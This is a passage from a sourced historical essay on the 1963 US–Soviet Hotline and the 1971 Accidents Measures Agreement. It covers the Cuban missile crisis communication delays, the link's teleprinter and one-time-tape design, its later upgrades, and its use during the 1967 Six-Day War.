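# The 1963 Hotline and the 1971 US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement

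## What danger were the two agreements meant to reduce?

The Hotline and the Accidents Measures Agreement were arrangements between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, their long rivalry after the Second World War. Neither arrangement limited weapons. A memorandum of 20 June 1963 set up the Hotline, a link between Washington and Moscow that carried written messages and was never a telephone line. On 30 September 1971 the two countries signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, in which each promised to guard against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons and to notify the other of dangerous, unexplained incidents.

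Both agreements were meant to reduce the danger of a war that neither government had chosen. As Miller explains in *Nuclear Hotlines*, a nuclear exchange would have been so devastating that a deliberate attack seemed unlikely, and war would more probably result from an accident, a misreading or a failed message. That reasoning relies on deterrence, the expectation that fear of retaliation restrains anyone who considers the consequences. A message link and a promise to notify the other side would have done very little to stop a government that wanted a war.

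### How a war could start without a decision to fight

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed most of the routes to unintended nuclear war within a few days. After American officials found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. For most of a week, neither he nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could be sure what the other would do next.

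The plainest case is accidental use, in which a weapon detonates or launches through malfunction or human error, without anyone deciding to use it. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Both bombs fell to earth. Neither produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, officials in Washington would have had to work out quickly, perhaps with damaged communications, whether the bomb was American or Soviet. Soviet leaders would have badly needed them to get the answer right but would have had little means of helping them.

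A crisis put more weapons in places where accidents could happen. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Chang and Kornbluh, 1998) lists the measures the United States took on 22 October 1962. Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, began keeping an eighth of its B-52s in the air around the clock and sent 183 smaller B-47 bombers to thirty-three civilian and military airfields. The air defence command dispersed 161 aircraft, and for the first time in its history all the aircraft carried nuclear weapons.

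Unauthorized use means firing a weapon without a lawful order. Kennedy evidently thought this possible. On the same day, according to Chang and Kornbluh, he directed that the commanders of the American Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey be personally instructed to destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without his authorization.

A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening. The term usually refers to errors by radars, satellites and computers, but people can raise false alarms too. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, had a few coded telephone signals for emergencies, including one for imminent war. He apparently sent that signal on 22 October, when he learned that he was about to be arrested. Western analysts did not believe it, and Kennedy's crisis committee never heard of it. The analysts were right, but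 they were dismissing a warning from one of their best sources on the day American forces around the world went to a higher state of alert.

Military movements can be misread even when every sensor works. On 23 October Kennedy's advisers learned that Soviet submarines were unexpectedly moving into the Caribbean, and that Moscow had sent an "extraordinary number" of coded messages to its ships. The Americans did not know what the messages said, and they could have been orders to turn back or to fight. The Soviets could misread American movements too, because an air force that scatters its bombers to protect them from a first strike looks much like one preparing to strike first.

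Fear of a surprise attack can also provoke one. If a leader believes that the enemy is about to strike, and that whoever strikes first will come off better, waiting starts to look reckless. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, reasoned partly in this way on the night of 26 October. *TWE Remembers*, a series from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), recounts that he became convinced an American invasion was imminent and sent Khrushchev a telegram urging a nuclear first strike on the United States if the invasion came.

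Missiles increased the danger because they left so little time to find a mistake. Commanders can recall a bomber during the hours it takes to fly between continents, but nobody can recall an intercontinental missile, which arrives in about half an hour. An officer with a doubtful warning therefore had minutes to check it, report it to his superiors and get a decision, and a leader who wanted to ask the other side what was happening had to do so within the same half hour.

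### Why rivals had an interest in common

An accidental nuclear war would have harmed both governments, whereas in most of their competition one side's loss was the other's gain. Even if Khrushchev had perfected every lock and chain of command in the Soviet forces, a fault in an American bomber could still have killed him. He also depended on American officers to judge correctly what his ships and submarines were doing. Each government therefore had a selfish reason to want its enemy to have better control of its weapons and better information. Kennedy spoke in June 1963 of a "mutually deep interest" in avoiding war. Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, had made much the same point at the height of the crisis, writing that only lunatics or suicides would start such a war, since each side knew that the other would answer in kind.

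Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war, but they also had competing interests. In one letter, Khrushchev warned Kennedy that nobody would be able to stop a war once it began, and asked him to recall his fleet, using the shared danger as a bargaining tool. Candour was also risky, because a government that admits to a faulty radar or a missing bomb shows its enemy where it is weak. Rivals who want to avoid accidents therefore have a reason to talk but may still withhold information, and this problem shaped much of the later history of the two agreements.

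Misreading was hard to cure because of a process that political scientists call a spiral. One state arms because it feels threatened. Its neighbour sees the weapons but not the motive and arms in turn, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up much closer to war even if neither wants it. Khrushchev wrote that a cannon guarding a frontier is defensive but becomes offensive once someone adds troops to advance behind it. He was arguing his own case, and the missiles in Cuba could reach American cities whatever he meant by them, but he was right that weapons alone do not show what their owner intends.

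A confidence-building measure is a step rivals take to make their actions easier to read and less alarming, without limiting their weapons. Examples include giving advance notice of a large military exercise and posting an observer at an airfield. Such measures are meant to reduce the guessing about motives that feeds the spiral. According to Miller, the Hotline qualified both because leaders could use it to explain themselves and because building it let each side show the other that it took the danger seriously. But a government can also use the same channel to mislead. Two days into the blockade of Cuba, the Soviet Union still claimed there were no offensive weapons on the island, and a faster line would have carried that false claim sooner.

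### The idea of a direct line before the crisis

The idea of the Hotline is older than the Cuban crisis, from which popular histories tend to date it, though not quite as old as some of them claim. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed technical history, says the Soviets publicly proposed a direct line in 1954. The State Department's narrative, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, says only that in that year the Soviet Union became the first country to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack, and that it also voiced concern about accidental war. The Hotline grew from those worries, but a safeguard against surprise attack need not involve a line between leaders, so the State Department's more cautious version seems safer.

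In 1958, at Western initiative, experts from both sides met in Geneva for a Conference of Experts on Surprise Attack. The talks broke off without conclusive results, although they did prompt technical research. In the same year, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling proposed a hotline between the superpowers. A direct telephone line also features in Peter Bryant's 1958 novel *Red Alert*, which Stanley Kubrick later adapted into the film *Dr. Strangelove*. According to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, Schelling credited the book with making both governments more aware of the benefits of direct communication. He wanted a hotline because leaders might need to talk to keep a war limited or to stop one that began by mistake, and it would then be too late to set up a link.

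The public campaign for a hotline came from Jess Gorkin, editor of *Parade*, a supplement to Sunday newspapers across the United States. On 20 March 1960 he published an open letter to President Dwight Eisenhower and Khrushchev under the heading "RE: ACCIDENTAL WAR". According to This Day in Quotes, a blog on the origins of sayings, the letter ended with the question "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" Gorkin also pressed the idea on both presidential candidates that year, Kennedy and Richard Nixon, and on Khrushchev in person during a visit to the United States. In an editorial of 30 October 1960 he suggested modelling the line on the red telephones that Strategic Air Command used for its own emergencies. Soldiers and diplomats reportedly disliked the thought of a president talking to the Russians without their knowledge, and nothing came of it.

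Officials meanwhile put the idea into disarmament proposals, where it stalled. Kennedy's disarmament programme of September 1961 included a commission to study risks such as "failure of communication". In April 1962 the United States submitted a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva, with a clause on "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet Union added a similar point to its own draft on 16 July, so three months before the crisis both governments had endorsed on paper better communication between leaders. But the Soviet measures were inseparable from a plan for general and complete disarmament, which was making no progress.

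Kennedy was lukewarm about a hotline. A week after the Soviet amendment, a reporter asked whether he planned a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies, and he said he had not arranged one. *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev* quotes him as saying, "I think the problem is not, at the present time, communications." He thought the problem was a difference of viewpoint, which is still a good reason not to expect much from a hotline. Within three months, however, he faced a crisis that involved both communications and differing viewpoints.

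### How slowly messages moved in October 1962

Nearly every account of the Hotline repeats that Washington took almost twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's 3,000-word letter of 26 October. In it, he outlined a settlement in which Soviet ships would carry no arms to Cuba, the United States would promise not to invade, and Soviet military specialists would then have no reason to stay. The sources support this figure for the delay well. *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, a State Department volume of official documents, gives most of the times, CFR converts the hour of delivery to Washington time, and the telegram's heading supplies the final step.

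| Step on 26 October 1962 | Washington time | Time since delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger hands the letter to the US embassy in Moscow | 9:43 a.m. | 0 |
| Embassy dates its telegram with the translation | 12 noon | 2 h 17 min |
| First section reaches the State Department | 6:00 p.m. | 8 h 17 min |
| Last section reaches the State Department | 9:00 p.m. | 11 h 17 min |
| State Department passes the text to the White House | 9:15 p.m. | 11 h 32 min |

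"Nearly twelve hours" is therefore fair, while the "more than 12 hours" in *In Case of Emergency the Washington-Moscow Hotline Turns 50* is a slight overstatement. The figure of 3,000 words is also rounded up. "Decode" is misleading because it suggests that clerks in Washington struggled to decipher the letter. The embassy translated the letter before sending it. If the date on the telegram is roughly when transmission began, the first part of the text arrived about six hours later and the rest about three hours after that. The times alone don't show how much of the delay was spent enciphering and how much was spent waiting for a circuit.

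American intelligence had estimated on 20 October that the operational missiles in Cuba could be fired within eight hours of a decision to launch. Khrushchev's peace offer took longer than that to reach the president after arriving at the embassy.

It was probably worse than usual. Time magazine reported the following spring that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours, and 27east gives six hours as the usual time. The United States also had trouble getting messages to its envoys in allied capitals. On 22 October the American envoys briefed the French president and the British prime minister without a complete copy of Kennedy's speech, because only part of the text had come through. Kennedy could make up for such problems with the British by telephone, and he and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan spoke as often as three times a day.

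Both sides improvised quicker routes, but nobody could be sure who was speaking for whom. At lunchtime on 26 October, Alexander Fomin, the chief of Soviet intelligence in Washington, put an offer much like Khrushchev's to John Scali, a television correspondent, who took it to the State Department. It reached officials hours before Khrushchev's letter did. Kennedy and his advisers took the two for a coordinated approach, but, as CFR relates, Fomin was acting on his own initiative. The mistake did no obvious harm, but if Fomin had made a harsher offer, they might have thought that came from Moscow too.

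Before the White House had an answer ready, a second, tougher message arrived from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers now had two contradictory letters and had to guess which represented Soviet policy. They chose to answer the first. On the evening of 27 October the White House cabled the reply to Moscow, handed a copy to the Soviet embassy in Washington and released the text to the press, according to the cover note to Kennedy (1962), *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*.

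Khrushchev accepted the next day, and he too did so publicly, by radio. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, received his instructions an hour and a half after the broadcast. Dobrynin (1962) reported to Moscow that, in explaining this to Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, he had blamed a delay at the telegraph station. President Kennedy (1962) told Khrushchev in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* that he was answering the broadcast even though he had not yet received the official text.

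A faster line would not have made the two letters agree, and some of the forced delay arguably gave tired men time to think. But broadcasting is a poor way to bargain because every concession is immediately public, and a leader who needs to explain a stray aircraft or an unplanned explosion cannot count on the other side to be listening. On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the broadcast, the United States again proposed a direct link, this time as a measure the two governments could adopt without agreeing on anything else.

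## What did the 1963 memorandum create, and how did the hotline work?

According to Miller, the American officials' paper "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication" (12 December 1962) argued that governments easily see provocation where none is intended, and that in a crisis "erroneous assessments" can lead to a rapid and disproportionate response. Most of the remedies it proposed were old, but the Soviet Union could now accept all of them together or just one.

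### Why the two governments could agree on a line and little else

Until then, proposals for better communication between leaders had always included other measures. Kennedy's programme of September 1961 also called for advance notice of military movements, observation posts at transport centres and air bases, and extra inspections. The American draft treaty of April 1962 added an exchange of military missions. The Soviet amendments of July 1962 likewise included advance notice of large movements and an exchange of missions, along with a ban on joint manoeuvres by the forces of two or more states. The two governments therefore agreed on paper about several measures besides communication, but the Soviet Union still presented its measures as a package.

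Most of these measures would have required someone to give something up. Observers at air bases would have learned a good deal about how ready the other side's bombers were. A ban on joint manoeuvres would have ended the exercises of NATO, the American-led alliance. The committee in Geneva was also stuck on a treaty to ban nuclear tests, largely over inspection. The United Nations' *Rapport de la Conférence du Comité des dix-huit puissances sur le désarmement* (1963) reproduces a letter to Kennedy of 19 December 1962 in which Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil. He wanted the precautions against spying that an American negotiator had suggested, which included flying the inspectors to the site in Soviet aircraft with covered windows. The committee still had no test ban to report in April.

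A direct line needed no inspectors, because each government could test it by sending a message and waiting for a reply. Neither side had to move forces or reveal military secrets. Each leader also remained free to ignore the other's messages. That freedom is probably the best explanation for why this measure could go ahead alone, but it is also a reason to expect less from it than from the measures that did not go ahead.

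Moscow still took almost four months to agree. In February 1963, according to the United Nations report, the Soviet delegation proposed a declaration against stationing strategic nuclear delivery systems on foreign territory, and then a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. On 5 April the chief Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, accepted the hotline without tying it to either proposal.

He and his American counterpart, Charles Stelle, met privately four days later. The British hinted that they would like to join, but the Americans were cool to the idea, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest* (1963). If Britain joined, France might demand the same, and the hot line could grow into a "hot network" and lose much of its value. Tsarapkin called the agreement in principle the wider conference's only positive achievement in a year.

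Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the memorandum in Geneva on 20 June, about ten weeks after that first meeting, and it took effect the same day. The White House (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward", which seems about right. Miller counts it as the two countries' first bilateral arms control agreement, although it did not restrict any weapons.

### What the memorandum and its annex required

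The main text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) is three short paragraphs long. The governments agreed to set up the link "as soon as technically feasible", for use "in time of emergency". Each was to handle the arrangements on its own territory, keep the link working continuously, and deliver any message promptly to its head of government.

The memorandum did not define an emergency. The Americans had argued in December that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the link. They suggested keeping it for something like a military crisis that was moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy, but added that other uses would do it no harm. The memorandum also did not require leaders to send messages, answer them or tell the truth in them. There was no duty to report particular events until the 1971 agreement.

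The annex provided for two duplex circuits, meaning that each could carry traffic in both directions at once. A telegraph cable carried the messages between Washington and Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier, in Morocco, let the operators coordinate their work and carried the messages if the cable failed. Each end had teleprinters, machines that print text typed at a distance.

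The negotiators divided the work and the bills as follows:

| Item | Who supplied or paid |
|---|---|
| Cable, Washington to London | United States paid |
| Cable, London to Helsinki | Each paid half |
| Cable, Helsinki to Moscow | Soviet Union paid |
| Radio circuit | Each paid for the messages it sent |
| Four sets of English-language teleprinter equipment for Moscow | United States supplied, free of charge |
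| Four sets of Russian-language teleprinter equipment for Washington | Soviet Union supplied, free of charge |
| Four sets of encoding equipment for Moscow | United States supplied, Soviet Union paid |

Each delivery came with tools, operating instructions and a year's supply of spare parts. The annex also required the equipment to meet international telegraph standards and let the two countries' technical agencies settle operating questions without diplomatic talks.

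Installation took seventy-one days from the signing. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, the American teleprinters left for Moscow on 13 July aboard Ambassador Averell Harriman's plane, and the Soviet sets, built in East Germany, reached Washington on 20 August. Crypto Museum gives 13 July as the day the link opened, which is about seven weeks too early. On 30 August the Americans tested every letter and number key by sending a sentence about a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy dog, followed by the ten digits. Moscow replied with a poetic description of the setting sun.

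### How a message travelled

The American terminal was in the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon's basement, a location that surprised the defence secretary in 1967. The Soviet one was supposedly in the Kremlin, although Leonid Brezhnev, a later Soviet leader, told American journalists that it was across Red Square in the Communist Party's headquarters. Neither terminal was on a leader's desk, and civilians ran the Soviet one while soldiers ran the American one. In *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*, Vergun (2013) interviewed Glenn Nordin, a translator at the Pentagon terminal from 1963 to 1966, who described teams of an officer translator, an enlisted translator and a teletype operator. The teams evidently had spare time, because their superiors also had them edit a daily summary of military events.

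Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. If the Kremlin had used the hotline to send a letter as long as Khrushchev's of 26 October 1962, roughly 3,000 words, Soviet officials would have drafted it in Russian. An operator would have typed it on a teleprinter, and a cipher machine would have scrambled each character before it reached the cable.

The line ran at 50 baud, or 50 pulses a second, which Cryptolog (1983), the in-house magazine of the US National Security Agency, equates to 66 words a minute. A teleprinter of this kind uses seven and a half pulses for each character, five for the character itself and the rest to mark its start and end. The line could therefore carry 400 characters a minute, or about 66 words of six characters, counting the space. At that speed, 3,000 words take about 45 minutes.

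In the Pentagon, a second cipher machine would have unscrambled the characters and a Soviet-supplied printer would have typed out the Russian. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, when a real message arrived, the staff locked the doors and then answered directly to the president. The duty translator read the text to judge its urgency. If it was urgent, he telephoned the president on a secure line and translated aloud. Otherwise he sent a rough written translation to the White House and later worked with State Department translators on an official version.

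The letter of October 1962 took eleven and a half hours to reach the White House from the American embassy in Moscow. In The World's *U.S.-Russia hotline celebrates 50th anniversary* (2013), the diplomat Jack Matlock says the embassy spent around two hours translating a message and checking the translation, then copied it onto a telegraph form for the code room, where somebody keyed it in again before transmission. The Hotline eliminated the copying and the wait for a circuit, but not the need for translation. If the letter had come over the Hotline and the Pentagon's translators had worked at the embassy's pace, they would have finished the English text in a little under three hours. A rough version would have been ready much sooner, since they could have started on the first page while the rest was still printing.

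The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* puts transmission time at "just a few minutes", which is true of short messages. A 200-word message took three minutes. In the half hour an intercontinental missile took to arrive, the line could carry about 2,000 words in one direction, with no time left to translate them. For a leader to ask about a suspicious radar reading and get an answer before impact, both messages would have had to be short.

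*National Security Decision Directive Number 186* (1985), a formerly secret order from President Ronald Reagan, sets out the rules for outgoing messages most clearly. Only the president or someone he had specifically designated could release a message, and two people had to take part in sending it so that no one could transmit by mistake. Routine traffic went through the Pentagon terminal, but a terminal in the White House could lock out all the others. Only the president could reveal that anyone had used the link. This secrecy makes the hotline's history hard to write, and the Arms Control Association notes that the governments have never released an official list of its uses.

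### Why writing, and not a telephone

Kennedy had telephoned the British prime minister during the Cuban crisis, but they shared a language. With Khrushchev he would have needed interpreters working at speed, and either leader could have acted on an interpreter's mistake. Printed messages avoided that danger, as Cryptolog explains, and left both governments with a record of the exact words. They also gave the recipient time to think and consult, without the need to respond at once as on the telephone.

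Text was also easy to encrypt very well, whereas engineers in the 1960s could hardly scramble a voice well enough for conversations at this level. Better methods for voice came later, but they were national secrets that neither side would have given the other.

Two people on the telephone can hear hesitation and clear up a misunderstanding in seconds, but in writing they may take an hour to discover that they mean different things by a word. The designers still chose writing because they judged a hasty answer to be the greater risk in a crisis. Given the languages involved and the equipment of the time, that was probably the right choice.

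### How rivals shared a cipher

The messages passed through several countries and over a radio circuit that anyone might overhear, so the two governments needed a cipher that outsiders could not break. They also had to share it without revealing anything about their own codes to each other.

The hotline encrypted messages with a one-time tape. A teleprinter represents each character as a row of five positions on a paper tape, each punched or blank, which can be written as five ones and zeros. A second tape, the key tape, carries random rows of the same kind. The cipher machine compares the two rows position by position and outputs 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If *m* is the message, *k* the key and *c* the result, then *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ stands for that comparison.

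The letter A, for example, is 11000. With a key row of 01101, the machine sends 10101. The receiving machine has an identical key tape and compares 10101 with 01101, which gives 11000, so the printer types an A. An eavesdropper who intercepts only 10101 learns nothing about the letter, because every letter has a key row that would produce 10101. The method is unbreakable if the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused.

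The secrecy therefore depended entirely on the tape, so the two governments could use an ordinary commercial machine, the ETCRRM, which cost about $1,000. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) confirms that a Norwegian company built the machines for both ends. Crypto Museum says the manufacturer was regarded as neutral, though Norway belonged to NATO and the company was a subsidiary of the American firm ITT. With this method, who made the machine hardly mattered, as long as it only mixed the tapes.

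Each government made the key tapes for the messages it sent, so it did not have to trust the other to produce good random numbers. An identical copy of each tape then had to reach the other capital by hand. Under the annex, copies for the Moscow terminal went through the Soviet embassy in Washington, and copies for the Washington terminal went through the American embassy in Moscow, so each side apparently collected the other's tapes abroad and carried them home. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* describes the reverse, with each government shipping tapes to its own embassy for delivery. The treaty text is the better authority for what the two sides agreed, although practice may have differed.

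The drawback of one-time tape was its bulk, because the tape has to be as long as everything it encrypts. A 3,000-word letter used about 18,000 characters of key, or about 45 metres of tape at the standard spacing. The test messages used up tape as well.

### Test messages and a farmer's plough

Operators tested the line every hour, with Washington sending on even hours and Moscow on odd hours. The test messages had to exercise the equipment without giving offence. Nordin told Vergun that he sent passages from an American school geography book, and others chose poems, short stories or writing about nature and music. With hourly tests, a broken circuit could go unnoticed for an hour at most. The tests also kept the staff in practice, since the line might carry no real message for months.

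The cable broke several times. Cryptolog lists a fire in a Baltimore manhole, a Finnish farmer who dug up the line with his tractor, a deep-sea trawler, and a bulldozer in Copenhagen. None of these incidents was related to the Cold War. Each time, the backup radio circuit provided for in the annex took over, but radio suffered from atmospheric interference. Because the cable ran through several other countries, an accident in any of them could cut it during a crisis, when it was needed most.

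### Satellites, fax and e-mail

Those mishaps and advances in satellites since 1963 led to the first major upgrade. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one working group at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the nuclear weapons negotiations the two countries opened in 1969, dealt with accidents and a parallel group dealt with the Hotline. Each group produced its own agreement, and the governments signed both on 30 September 1971. The two agreements are easy to confuse, but the Hotline agreement dealt only with the link's equipment and operation.

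The new design used two satellite systems, so that one could carry the traffic if the other failed. The United States provided a circuit through Intelsat, a commercial system, and the Soviet Union provided one through its Molniya II satellites. Under the *Annex to the Agreement* (1971), each country built and paid for a ground station on its own soil for the satellites the other provided. Each also had to warn the other before changing its satellites in a way that might disturb the link. Each could now have several terminals, but connect only one at a time. The circuits had "telephone band-width", a technical phrase that has led some writers to believe, wrongly, that the Hotline acquired a telephone in the 1970s.

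Bringing the satellites into service took more than six years. The American station for the Soviet Molniya satellites, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, was finished in April 1974 and cost $7.5 million. Joint testing began in December 1975, and the link opened in January 1978. Satellites above the equator cannot reach the far north of Russia, so Soviet engineers put the Molniya satellites in elongated orbits that climbed to nearly 25,000 miles over the northern hemisphere and then dropped to about 300 miles. Each satellite stayed in view of both countries for around eight hours at a time, so about every six hours one of the two 60-foot antennas at Fort Detrick had to find the next satellite and take over. The switch usually interrupted the circuit for 14 to 20 seconds.

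The technicians at the station could not read the leaders' messages, but they had their own channel to their Soviet counterparts, who often began with "Good morning, esteemed colleagues". The Soviets sent congratulations on the Fourth of July, and the Americans sent theirs on the anniversary of Sputnik, the first satellite.

In peacetime the station was very reliable. Cryptolog gives its total downtime for 1983 as 35 minutes, or more than 99.99 per cent availability. The two governments counted any interruption longer than five milliseconds as a failure, and even by that standard the system averaged more than 835 hours between failures. But Miller quotes the strategic analyst Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the link could not survive a strategic nuclear exchange. It was therefore much better suited to preventing a war than to ending one, although Schelling had wanted it for both.

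The satellites did not make the hotline faster, and messages still moved at 66 words a minute. In 1982 and 1983 President Reagan proposed several times that the two countries speed up the line or add voice. After four rounds of talks, they settled on fax in the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1984). The new equipment sent 4,800 bits a second and came into service in 1986. It could carry maps and drawings, which show a ship's position better than prose. The maker of the fax machines quoted forty seconds a page, so a ten-page letter would have taken under seven minutes. Random numbers on floppy disks replaced the paper key tapes. The operators ran both the fax and the teletype until 1988, when they switched the teletype off.

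Engineers replaced the fax with scanned files in 1995, according to the U.S. Army's *Maintaining the 'Hotline'* (2019), and later with a dedicated computer network. Since 1 January 2008 the leaders' messages have gone by e-mail, over two satellite links and a fibre-optic cable, while the operators coordinate by chat. Transmission is now almost instant, so the slow parts are drafting, translating and deciding.

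A telephone was eventually added alongside the Hotline. In 2013 a White House spokeswoman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that the direct connection included telephone and e-mail and would soon have video. The telephone seems to be a separate line that runs over the same satellites and apparently dates from a 1990 agreement. The presidents use it for routine calls, which their staffs usually schedule in advance so that interpreters can be present, and keep the written link for crises.

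## How did leaders use the hotline in crises?

For almost four years the hotline carried little except test messages. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* repeats a report that the Americans used it on the day of President Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, but the State Department's *217. Editorial Note* calls a Soviet message of 5 June 1967 the first substantive one. According to Miller, neither the American nor the Soviet leader used the line in the weeks before that message, as Egypt and Israel moved towards war.

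The Six-Day War, which began on 5 June 1967, is by far the best documented case. Israel struck Egypt's airfields and then fought Jordan and Syria too. Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides, and each worried about being dragged into a fight with the other. In six days, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged twenty hotline messages. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* covers them alongside telegrams and officials' notes from the same days. The files are American, so Johnson's reasons are much easier to follow than Kosygin's.

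At least twelve of the twenty messages were mainly about stopping the fighting, although *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* describes them as mostly about the movements of the two navies.

### The first two days

Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent the first message at 5:25 a.m., through a channel other than the hotline. He told the Soviet foreign minister that the United States was "astonished and dismayed" by the fighting and wanted the UN Security Council to end it. Kosygin's message arrived over the hotline at 7:59. He agreed that the fighting had to stop and urged Johnson to "exert appropriate influence" on Israel.

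The Soviets wanted Johnson at the American end before they began, and they asked more than once when he would be there. That is probably why Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, telephoned him at 7:57, two minutes before the official time of receipt. The time of the call comes from the library notes to Kosygin (1967), *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. McNamara had expected the American terminal to be in the White House rather than the Pentagon. He ordered a hasty connection to the White House, which later got its own terminal. Staff sent messages from that terminal by pneumatic tube to the Situation Room, the president's crisis centre.

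Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, recalled in a recording transcribed in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* that Kosygin's message arrived at about 8:15 that morning and the answer went out at about 8:47. In *159. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson promised to use all American influence to end the fighting and said he was pleased that Kosygin was doing the same. The exchange required neither man to do anything new, but within an hour of the first message each had told the other in writing that he wanted a short war.

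The operators also caused a small misunderstanding. In *245. Memorandum of Conversation*, Davis recorded the recollections of Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was with Johnson for much of the week. Thompson said that the American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin, and that Johnson's first message was therefore addressed to "Comrade Kosygin". The Soviets wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Dobrynin, the ambassador to Washington, was at the Moscow end and guessed what had happened. The published text of Johnson's message opens with "Dear Mr. Kosygin", so either the operators sent a different greeting or Thompson's memory was slightly off.

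Cairo had accused American carrier aircraft of joining the attacks on Egypt. On 6 June, in *175. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson called this an invention and asked Kosygin to correct it, "Since you know where our carriers are". According to the American fleet commander, Soviet ships had shadowed the carriers since 2 June and could confirm that they had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt. The appeal was clever because Kosygin could check the claim without trusting Johnson, but it had no visible effect. Four days later Johnson was still asking him to state the facts in public.

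Johnson also proposed a cease-fire combined with a withdrawal behind the old armistice lines. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer, and in the meantime his UN ambassador accepted a resolution that called only for a cease-fire, which left Israeli troops where they stood. Johnson's advisers were surprised and elated. Thompson told Davis that they would probably have agreed to a withdrawal, but they decided to take what the Soviet ambassador had given them. Johnson used his evening message to "nail down" the weaker resolution.

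Thompson thought that the Soviets had "suffered from a communications problem", since their ambassador had agreed to a resolution that Kosygin now wanted to back out of. If Thompson was right, the problem was between Moscow and its own delegation in New York, so the hotline could not fix it.

### The attack on the USS Liberty

On the morning of 8 June, aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. The commander of the Sixth Fleet, the American naval force in the Mediterranean, ordered eight armed attack aircraft into the air from two carriers, with fighters to cover them. In *206. Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)*, Martin (1967) declared the attackers hostile and authorized his pilots to use force, "including destruction", to protect the ship.

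Washington did not yet know who had attacked, and Egypt seemed the most likely culprit. Armed planes from American carriers were about to fly towards the Egyptian coast, two days after Cairo had accused those carriers of bombing Egypt. The documents that the State Department published with Martin's telegram record the next few hours in detail.

| Washington time, 8 June | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:00 a.m. | The attack on the Liberty begins |
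| 9:39 a.m. | Martin authorizes his pilots to use force |
| 10:15 a.m. | A State Department official telephones the Soviet embassy to explain the flight |
| 10:40 a.m. | Martin orders "Recall all strikes" |
| 10:45 a.m. | The Pentagon receives word that Israel attacked the ship by mistake |
| 11:17 a.m. | Johnson's message leaves over the hotline |
| 11:24 a.m. | The Moscow terminal receives it |
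| 12:20 p.m. | Kosygin replies that he has passed it to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser |

The hotline message came an hour after a telephone call on the same subject and 37 minutes after the fleet commander had called the planes back. It was also not fully frank. Johnson mentioned only one of the two carriers and told Kosygin that investigation was the "sole purpose" of the flight, although the pilots' orders went well beyond investigating.

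Participants nevertheless regarded this as the hotline's best moment. Rostow wrote the same day that the link existed partly "to avoid misinterpretation of military moves and incidents". Thompson said it had made a big impression on the Russians. Rusk told senators that the government had used the line "for the purpose for which it was invented", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. He said the message went out while Washington still suspected Egypt, but the hotline text already named Israel, so his description fits the telephone call much better.

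Johnson had asked Kosygin to tell the "proper parties", and an hour later Kosygin's reply confirmed in writing that he had done so. This was useful because Arab governments were breaking off relations with the United States, while Moscow could reach Nasser at once. However, Kosygin referred to a "Liberty type ship", as though Liberty were a class of vessel, so the State Department official had to call the embassy again to explain that it was the ship's name.

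The most useful message of the day was probably Israel's admission that it had attacked by mistake. Rusk told the Israeli ambassador that he was dismayed by the attack, but that Israel's speed in reporting it might have avoided "very serious consequences". Israel sent the report through a naval attaché in Tel Aviv, without any special equipment or agreement.

### Kosygin's threat of 10 June

By 9 June the war had moved to Israel's border with Syria. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that day that Moscow wanted above all to avoid a confrontation with the United States, citing how quickly Kosygin had made contact on the first morning. They also suspected that the Soviets had accepted the bare cease-fire of 6 June because they feared a disastrous Arab defeat, a simpler explanation than Thompson's.

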